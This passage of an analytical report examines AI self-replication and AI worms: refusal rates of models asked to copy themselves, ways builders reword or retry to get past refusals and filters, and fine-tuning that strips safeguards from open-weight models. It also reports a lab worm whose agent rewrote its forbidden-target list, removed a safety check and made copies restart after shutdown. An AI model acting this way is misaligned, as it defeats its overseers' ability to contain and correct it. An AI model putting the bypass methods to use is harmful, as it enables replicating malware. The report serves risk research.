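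| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 19% | 16 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 14% | 6 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 29 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 0 | none made | none made |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 33% | 0 | none made | none made |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 56% | 12 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

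The first three figures are the oddest because they all describe one model, Qwen3.5-122B, with the same weights. It refused most requests at the first hop, none at the second and more than three quarters at the third. The researchers attribute the third figure to the name of the target application, which appeared in the prompt, and they switched to a different application when they noticed the problem. More generally, refusals varied with the wording of the request, so a refusal rate from one experiment applies to a model with a particular set of prompts and could be quite different with another set.

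The refusal rate of OpenAI's models rose with each release, from 6% to 56% over seven months, while that of Anthropic's models showed no steady trend. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, was also among the more willing. It refused one request in ten and needed fewer than two runs per copy. Qwen3.6-27B needed 3.7 runs per copy, but a builder running it would not have to get past Anthropic's filters and bans, as one using Opus 4.6 would. Comparisons between the commercial models and the Qwen models are rough because the two groups received somewhat different instructions.

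The Qwen models' refusals often cited unauthorised access, so they were prompted by the break-in and perhaps not by the copying. That would fit the Fudan results, where the agents had permission to use the new container and did not refuse to replicate. If so, the table overstates how often a model would refuse a builder who rents the servers, since that builder never has to ask it to break into anything. A request to copy an agent to a rented machine looks much like routine system administration.

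### What refusals cost the builder

Suppose a model refuses with probability *p*, and succeeds with probability *s* when it does not refuse. The average number of attempts for each success is then

1 / ((1 − *p*)*s*).

At the first hop, Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47. A builder would have needed about 14 attempts for each working copy, compared with about 5 if the model had never refused. A refusal rate of *p* multiplies the number of attempts by 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.6 here. The multiplier would be 10 at a refusal rate of 90% and 100 at 99%, regardless of how capable the model is.

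The difference is smaller in time and money. The two processors that ran Qwen3.5-122B rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and a replication took 30 minutes to an hour, so five full attempts would cost the builder at most about $40. A model that refuses usually does so near the start. If each of the nine or so refusals that come with those attempts took five minutes, they would add about 45 minutes. That might discourage someone with a casual interest, but hardly anyone who has already set up the agent.

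Even 14 attempts is too high an estimate for a builder who learns from the refusals. The 124 runs used many different wordings, and the average is based on choosing among them at random for every attempt. A real builder would reuse a wording that the model had accepted. In the extreme case, the model always accepts 38% of the wordings and always refuses the rest. The builder meets fewer than two refusals, on average, before finding a wording that works. Ten working copies would take about 54 attempts, compared with 138 if each refusal were a matter of chance. Air and colleagues describe the refusals as inconsistent, so the real number is probably between these figures.

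Switching models takes even fewer resources. A builder who moved from Qwen3.5-122B to Qwen3.6-27B would need about a quarter as many attempts, counting refusals, and one processor instead of two.

In later generations, the builder is no longer there to rephrase a prompt that the model refuses. Each copy carries the prompt its parent passed on, and the model may refuse that prompt at a new target. The third-hop figures show how this could happen. Qwen3.5-122B had got through two targets, but the name of the third was enough to make most runs end in refusal. A builder can test a prompt on the first target, but can't know the names of all the machines that a worm will find later.

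The three hops roughly model a chain. If each copy gets one attempt and the measured rates apply, the chance of completing all three hops is about 1 in 930 without refusals and about 1 in 11,000 with them. Refusals make completing the chain about 12 times less likely, but in both cases the odds are low mainly because attempts fail for reasons other than refusal.

But a copy may get more than one attempt. *R* is the number of attempts a copy makes before someone shuts it down, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. At the average first-hop success rate, refusals included, 14 attempts would be enough for an *R* of 1. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder. A copy that tried once an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, which gives an *R* of about 17 at the first-hop rate and more than 3 at the third-hop rate.

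An *R* of 17 is unrealistic because the calculation assumes an endless supply of undefended machines with expensive processors. A shortage of such machines would probably limit a worm's spread long before refusals did. The calculation also assumes that something restarts the agent whenever it refuses, and that each restart has an independent chance of success. If the model always refuses a certain prompt for a certain target, 240 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Refusals by later copies are therefore most likely to break a chain of replication when they are consistent, but Air and colleagues recorded inconsistent refusals.

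The chain across four machines used Qwen3.6-27B, which refused 19% of the time at the first hop. If refusals were independent and equally likely at every hop, there was about a 54% chance that no agent in the chain would refuse. None did, and the prompt that worked on the first machine also worked on the later ones.

### Models that write replicators

A model can also help a builder by writing a replicator for somebody else to run. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, published in November 2026, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden asked a range of models to write one. He wanted tiny replicators. Those in his own experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, so even the largest was roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B. The simplest could only reproduce.

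Each replicator is a tiny model that has memorised a short computer program, which Hintze calls its genome, and produces it when prompted. When the program runs, it builds a new, untrained model and trains it to memorise the same genome. The new model produces the genome when prompted, and the cycle repeats. The replicators depend on a sealed environment to run their programs, much as a virus depends on a cell, and this environment gives them no network access.

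Hintze gave nine flagship models a description of this environment and up to five rounds to write a genome that worked in it. After each failure, the model received a report of what had gone wrong. Five of the nine wrote a genome whose copies could reproduce in turn. Two failed in all five rounds, and one was unavailable. Of seven open-weight models with between 14 and 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B wrote a working genome. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models he ran on local computers succeeded.

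The ninth flagship model was Claude Opus 5.5. A content filter at its provider blocked the direct request, which Hintze lists as a refusal, though the model itself never declined anything. The filter had not blocked the same work when it was part of a larger programming job. Working as Hintze's coding agent, Opus 5.5 had already written the genomes for all his other experiments and the environment they ran in.

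That is weak evidence about how models would respond to a real builder, because a replicator that can't leave its container is harmless and gives a model little reason to refuse. But it does illustrate a difficulty for filters. Legitimate research on replication can look the same as the early stages of a builder's work, and a filter that handles one request at a time checks only part of the job.

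### Exact copies do not evolve

Hintze mainly discusses evolution, which could make a replicator much more dangerous than its builder intended. Natural selection requires that offspring differ from their parents, that the next generation inherits those differences, and that some variants reproduce more than others. Copying a weights file produces identical copies, so natural selection has no differences to act on.

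The tiny replicators vary because a model that recites its genome from memory sometimes gets a character wrong. Most of these errors are fatal, because changing almost any character breaks a program. In the simplest genome, every mutation produced offspring that could not reproduce. Hintze therefore gave another version some lines that could change without breaking the program, and deliberately made it poor at copying itself. In a population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5% to 92% in 16 generations. Another version also carried instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. It learned to play perfectly in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

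Hintze next tried to make the weights evolve. Each replicator copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and followed them for up to 5,000 generations. The replicators initially handled 50% of the falling blocks correctly and never averaged more than about 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others survived because of a change that Hintze had not planned. In each of them, the same two-character mutation switched off the line of code that made the mutations, so the replicators copied themselves perfectly from then on and stopped evolving.

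A third way for a model to reproduce is by teaching, where the parent writes a large amount of text and a new model learns from it. This could in principle work for a model that can't read its own weights, but it takes a lot of computation and the copy is poor. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models. After about two days of training on a rented H200 processor, the child beat random guessing on standard tests by about a third of its parent's margin. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on a high-end home graphics card.

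A builder who wants working copies of a capable model will therefore copy the file, so every generation will have the same weights. The models won't become more capable over time, and their disposition to refuse won't change, whether the builder starts with a model that often refuses or one that never does. The choice of model at launch matters more for such a line than anything natural selection is likely to do to its weights.

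The instructions that each copy passes on can still change. Copies whose prompts the model accepts would leave more descendants, so over many generations, selection could produce wording that the model accepts without the builder there to supply it. This is conjecture, because every copy in the chain that Air and colleagues ran received the original prompt unchanged.

Hintze also suggests, without testing it, that an agent could copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on material the agent had inherited and altered. Unlike exact copying, this would let a lineage of agents change its own dispositions as it spread, including how readily its members refuse requests.

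## Whether refusals survive in models that anyone can download

A human builder can also fine-tune a model before launch. If the builder removes an open-weight model's refusals once, every copy of the altered file lacks them, so the refusal rate *p*, which would have lowered *R* in each generation, falls to zero. With Qwen3.5-122B, this would make a chain of three hops about 12 times as likely to succeed, if the model stayed as capable.

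A developer that has published the weights of a model cannot prevent people from removing the model's safeguards. At most, it can train the model before release so that the safeguards are hard to remove or there is little to gain by removing them.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer teaches it to refuse afterwards, with far less data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it. Someone could then restore the ability by undoing the model's habit of refusing, without having to teach the ability again.

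In 2023, very little fine-tuning was needed to remove most of a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, on ten examples through the company's own fine-tuning service. This cost less than 20 cents, and afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, on a hundred examples or fewer largely removed its safeguards, although developers use thousands or millions of examples to build such safeguards in. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened the refusals, though less.

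Both models are now obsolete, but later ones have not resisted tampering much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to strip the refusals from 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five that researchers had specially hardened. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, counting only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general-knowledge test. After the most effective attack, all 21 scored above 0.74. In a smaller trial, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.86 or more.

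OpenAI did much the same to gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving its performance on standard tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 report from the AI Security Institute, calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. With some recent models, a builder may not need to reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the institute's testers got past this just by repeating the request a few times.

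The 90% limit that Hossain and colleagues set roughly indicates when removing refusals would help a builder. A 10% fall in the success rate increases the number of attempts needed per working copy as much as a 10% refusal rate does. If fine-tuning reduced a model's success at replication by 10%, removing its refusals would still reduce the number of attempts needed if it had refused more than one request in ten.

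Few builders would have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removal onerous. But only the first person has to do that work. If a safeguard cost $10,000 to remove, most hobbyists would leave it alone, but once one of them had paid and posted the altered model, the others could download it for free.

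### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have nonetheless tried to make refusals last. In one method, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's weights to make it less effective. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests, but not harmless ones, disrupt its internal activity. The model should then be unable to give a useful answer to a harmful request even if it doesn't refuse.

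Researchers usually test a safeguard by counting how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands. Each step is one small adjustment to the model's weights after it has processed a batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, note that inventors of these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best ones withstand several hundred.

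Their own results were also poor. Among the five hardened models, the best defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Part of that drop came from the defended model ignoring the required answer format. They then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

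The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. After some tuning, one cut the harmfulness score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore protect refusals from careless fine-tuning or an attacker who gives up early. It would not stop a builder who can try 40 settings and keep the one that works best, as Hossain and colleagues did.

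### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals would not reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured using harmless questions. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two suspect keywords. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. A less strict version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

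They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on the biological questions and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist texts. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

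That is much more durable than anything in the previous tests, but the fine-tuning is not expensive to attempt. It took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which would cost between $100 and $140 at $3 or $4 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The research collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

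The filtered models easily used the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated every defence in the study.

Later work has made filtered models harder to retrain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the medical ability of a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters took 13 times as much text as restoring it after unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge.

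Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to adjust the model's weights every 50 steps during pretraining, making it worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. Two million tokens is still a small amount, equal to about 20 books or 0.01% of the pretraining data.

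These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies tested different abilities. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether a model could answer specialist questions. Both studies used models far less capable than the ones a builder would choose.

Filtering training data can also fail. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's ability in biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a more lasting effect in specialised protein models, though fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computation to recover it.

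### Replication uses ordinary skills

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that comes from a small, identifiable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it does not work for propensities, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model has to learn something about harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. Willingness to replicate is also a propensity, so filtering is unlikely to remove it.

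To replicate onto a machine it controls, an agent has to find and copy some files, install software and start a server. Ordinary manuals and programming forums explain all of this, and companies pay for AI agents that can do it. A developer could filter research on self-replicating agents out of the training data, but a model trained without it could probably still combine these skills when a builder told it to. Removing the skills themselves would ruin the model for most of its customers.

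The two main obstacles to attacking a filtered model would also be much lower. Texts on biological weapons are expensive to collect, but texts on running servers are free and plentiful. Since a filtered model can use information in its prompt, an agent that did not know how to install a program could look up the instructions.

Filtering might do more against AI worms than against agents that copy themselves to rented servers, because breaking into other people's computers takes more specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer overlaps closely with the knowledge needed to defend it. A model that could not recognise a security flaw would be little help to the people trying to fix it.

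Tamper-resistant refusals look more suitable in principle, since a model can keep its skills and decline only certain uses of them. But the developer would still have to decide which requests count as replication, and many of those look like routine system administration. Even if the developer could tell them apart, the defences tested so far would not stop a determined builder from removing the refusals.

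### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the models refused, which Wallace and colleagues considered inadequate because attackers would modify the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best training methods.

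The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. The cybersecurity results are more relevant to replication. Training on 264 hacking puzzles improved the model only a little, and neither version of it completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

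Removing refusals made no difference in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks. It failed because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. An agent with these general faults would also struggle to replicate. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

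According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either area. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biological tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

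Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with models that were already available. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter. The study also did not test replication.

In any case, that reassurance did not last long. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into an index of ability. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model released eight months later, scores about 152. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

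### How much time refusals buy

Refusals in closed models might still delay builders even if refusals in open-weight models are easy to remove. If every closed model reliably refused to help builders, or its provider's filters and bans stopped whatever it did not refuse, builders would have to wait for a good enough open-weight model. The delay would be about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models.

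In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average. For each day of the year to that point, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months.

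Hacking ability matters more for AI worms, and estimates of open models' lag in hacking are similar or slightly longer. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier on overall ability. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings.

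Models can get much better at replicating in a few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less than three months apart, and when Air and colleagues asked them to replicate, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of the runs it did not refuse and Opus 4.6 in 81%. In the AISI tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only about as well as Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Replication is also a long task, so Opus 4.5 is probably the better guide to what GLM-5.2 could do in the replication test.

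The value of the delay also depends on how many people could use a model to build a replicator. If 1,000 people could do so with the best closed model, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 28% in four months and 44% in seven. Perfect refusals would prevent those attempts. With 10,000 such people, they would prevent an average of three to six attempts over the same periods.

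Refusals can no longer delay the simplest kinds of replication, because Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 have managed them in tests and nobody can recall their weights. Refusals can now delay only what open-weight models still do badly, such as breaking into well-defended networks or staying hidden from people who are looking for them.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. That works only if the fixes reach users in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

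### What could change the lag

Several things could shorten the delay. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, to catch up without repeating all the original research. A leading company might publish its best weights, or a thief might steal and publish them. Closed models also don't refuse reliably yet. Opus 4.6 refused only one replication request in ten, so builders would not have had to wait unless Anthropic's filters or bans had stopped them.

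Other evidence suggests that open models lag further behind than the headline figures indicate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The private figure may be the better guide to self-replicating agents, because the machines a builder targets are not part of a public test.

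A sudden advance in closed models could also widen the gap. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match such jumps. Rules against publishing the most capable weights would widen the gap too. But when a company keeps its best model to itself, the lag behind that model should not be counted as a delay caused by refusals, because builders could not have used the model even if it never refused.

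Hardware adds a further delay for a replicator that carries its own weights, because few of the machines it could reach can run the best open-weight models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A builder who wants copies to run on home computers may therefore have to wait up to a year after a closed model first shows the necessary ability, instead of four to seven months.

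## Laboratory worms that run on open-weight models alone

A worm can partly overcome the hardware shortage if only some of its copies run a model. A copy on a weak machine can send queries to a copy on a stronger one and act on the responses. A team led from the University of Toronto built a prototype that works this way and tested it on a closed network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

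The worm runs on an open-weight model from 2025 instead of going through a provider. The researchers did not fine-tune the model, which fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind common in data centres. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it is designed to install the model there. That machine then runs the model for copies of the worm on ordinary servers, cameras and printers. The victims supply the hardware and electricity, so each new infection costs the builder nothing.

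### Seven days in an imitation company

The researchers set up a network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated small devices such as a printer and a security camera. Every machine had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software, careless settings or a reused password. The team did 15 runs, each lasting seven days without human help. Each run began with one agent on one machine, and that agent knew nothing about the rest of the network.

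On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. Its copies reached the fifth generation in a typical run and the seventh in the longest. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Because it could alter its own software, including the part that kept the logs, the researchers also inspected the machines directly to confirm the counts.

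The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but broke in only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it had a suitable plan but wrote faulty code to carry it out. All 15 attacks on one machine succeeded, while 53 of the 54 on another failed. The worm overcame these failures because nobody was removing its copies, so they could keep returning to a difficult machine until one got in.

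One agent with about 20 descendants after five generations corresponds to an *R* of roughly 1.5. That number would not apply to a real network, because having only 33 machines to infect lowered *R*, while having no opponents raised it.

Infections rose at a steady pace before levelling off, although a population in which every copy reproduces should grow faster and faster. The laboratory's hardware may partly explain the steady pace. All 15 runs shared 30 processors, so each run could handle only about ten requests to the model at a time, no matter how many copies it had. A worm that gained processors as it spread might speed up.

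Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up the published descriptions and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the worm's model could use information in its prompt that it had not learned in training. A worm could therefore exploit newly published flaws without a new model.

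The researchers left one run out of the results because they had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The agent found the passwords, shared them with its other copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network.

### What the test made easier

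In the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of processors in the laboratory rather than on the machines the worm had taken over, because the team had too few processors to put a real one in each suitable target. The pool stood in for machines that the worm had supposedly captured before it reached this network. Every request in these runs travelled back through the chain of copies to the first machine, so switching that machine off would presumably have cut all the copies off from their model, although Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure.

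The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with real processors. They gave the agent an administrator's login to each machine. In 22 of 32 attempts, it installed the model and started a copy that used it. It succeeded in starting a copy without its own model in 30 of 32 attempts. In the main runs, the worm usually captured about four of the five machines that were meant to have processors. At the measured success rate, with one attempt per machine, it would have had its model running on about three of those four.

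Three would probably be enough to keep a worm going, but none of the runs tested the whole cycle, in which a copy breaks into a machine, installs the model, and uses it to break into another machine. The chain of Qwen copies across four machines completed that cycle, though against much simpler targets.

The 33 machines also had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. On at least two machines, the worm began with an ordinary user's login. In a real company, vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the worm handles a vulnerable machine it has found, but not of how much of a company's network it would infect.

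The Toronto worm was also slow. It took five days to spread to about 17 machines, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. An attentive company would have had time to react. By contrast, WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

But the researchers also held the worm back by giving it no means of hiding and making no improvements that would mainly have helped it avoid detection. It therefore left a consistent trail that monitoring software could look for. A criminal would have more reason to hide that trail. The model was also small and already somewhat old, and better models should write code with fewer errors.

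### The drive to copy lay in the harness

The model supplied the reasoning, but it did not have to think of replicating or choose to, because people had already decided what the worm would do. They wrote a harness that divides each attack into stages, the last of which copy the worm to the new machine. When the agent finishes a stage, the harness checks the result and moves the agent to the next one.

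The model also consistently made errors when it wrote its own commands for installing the worm. The researchers therefore wrote tools that did most of the copying, and the model handled unexpected problems. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had gained control of.

Air and colleagues distinguish between propensity and capability. In the Toronto worm, the harness supplied the propensity to replicate and much of the capability. A model that had never shown any tendency to copy itself would have worked just as well, provided it answered the technical questions. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous replication by the end of 2025, which is reassuring but has no bearing on a worm like this one.

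Training a model not to replicate would not stop such a worm unless the model also refused the individual steps, such as finding a weakness or installing software on another machine. Security testers and system administrators ask for these same steps every day.

The model did take some steps that were not in the harness's instructions. Several times, the agent edited the worm's software after a failure. It rewrote a list of forbidden targets so that it could attack a machine on the list, and it removed a safety check that had stopped new copies from starting. In two runs, it arranged for copies to restart after somebody shut them down. The worm stayed inside the laboratory because the barriers containing it were outside the machines it could control.

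Better training might make a model less likely to do such things, which would help even in a worm, because a model that left the safety check alone would have produced fewer copies. But a builder who wants copies to restart can program the harness to restart them, as the Toronto team programmed it to do the copying.

Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underestimated small models because their harnesses were too simple. They cite as an example OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which relied mainly on further training to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. If they are right, a builder may gain more from a better harness than from a better model. A better harness could also make a model unsafe a year after its developer judged it safe to publish, even if the weights haven't changed.

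At present, the need for a good harness probably keeps more people from building a worm like this than refusals do. Six researchers worked on the Toronto prototype, and somebody without their skills would struggle to reproduce it. But a harness is software, so thousands of people can use one that a single person wrote.

Guan and colleagues withheld the code, the name of the model and the details of the tools, and are setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. In the questions and answers that accompany the paper, they defend publishing the rest, arguing that criminals and states are probably doing similar work already and that defenders need to know about it. This is a compromise between the openness of *The Progressive* and complete secrecy. It lets fewer people build the worm than full publication would, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

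### Are provider controls irrelevant?

Guan and colleagues call a provider's safety controls, such as refusing service or limiting the number of requests, "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. They mean that no improvement in those controls could stop it, because the worm never sends anything to a provider. To make this clear, they barred it from using any access keys for commercial models that it might find on its victims' machines.

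This is true almost by definition for filters, bans and limits on use, but it is less obvious for the model's own refusals. Qwen3.5-122B, also an open-weight model, refused 62% of Air and colleagues' requests at the first hop. Guan and colleagues argue that a builder who controls the software around a model can get past its refusals. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also report no refusals by their own model. A typical run must have involved thousands of requests, so even a 1% refusal rate would have produced dozens. Perhaps the model never refused, as with Qwen3.6-35B in the Palisade experiments. Or the harness may have hidden refusals, since it repeated a request when it could not interpret the answer, and it might have handled a refusal the same way.

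The analysis of failures doesn't show whether refusals stopped any attacks. The researchers had another model sort the failed attacks into a fixed list of causes that didn't include refusal, so any attack that failed because of a refusal would have appeared under another cause. They also didn't name the model the worm runs on, so nobody outside the team can measure how often it refuses such requests.

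The model in the Toronto harness might have refused less than the Qwen model did because the harness gave it one step at a time, and many of those steps look innocent on their own. Air and colleagues gave their agents the whole task, including the break-in, in one prompt. The published version omits most of the wording of the Toronto prompts, so it is unclear how much the model could tell about the overall purpose.

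Refusals did not prevent this worm from reaching 20 machines. The study is evidence that a builder can find an open-weight model that complies often enough to run a worm. It does not show that every open-weight model would comply, or that training these models to refuse has no effect.

Providers' controls could still matter before a worm is launched. A builder without the Toronto team's experience would want a capable model's help with the harness, and the most capable models are closed. Refusals, filters and bans could slow that builder down, particularly if the provider noticed that the separate requests were for parts of one worm.

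Refusals could also matter once a worm is running, if it tried to use a better model than its own. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm might use commercial access keys found on its victims' machines. Most of the prototype's failed break-ins were due to faulty code, which a stronger model would presumably write less often. A provider that blocked the worm's requests would not stop it, but would limit it to its own weaker model.

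How much weaker these worms are depends on which models are free to download, and the newer open-weight models do not seem to refuse much more reliably. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, so some caution about the comparison is sensible. But even at the 64% rate, an attacker who could retry would need fewer than two attempts on average.

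### Fifteen television boxes

The Toronto worm still needed access to an expensive processor. In a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman examined whether a worm could run without one. Such a worm might keep running on household devices after every data centre had removed it.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), or about $825 in total. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so the researchers split the model across all 15 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

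At the resulting speed of 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 boxes would take about three days to infect one new device. This rough estimate assumes that an infection takes 200 requests, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm needed, and that the model writes 500 tokens in answer to each, for a total of 100,000. After those three days, the worm would have one of the 15 additional boxes it needs to run a second copy of the model.

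Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, so they presumably have a faster process in mind. Many cheap devices are identical, so an agent that had worked out how to infect one could reuse the method on the next with little further reasoning. A smaller model would also run faster and need fewer machines, but it would make more mistakes.

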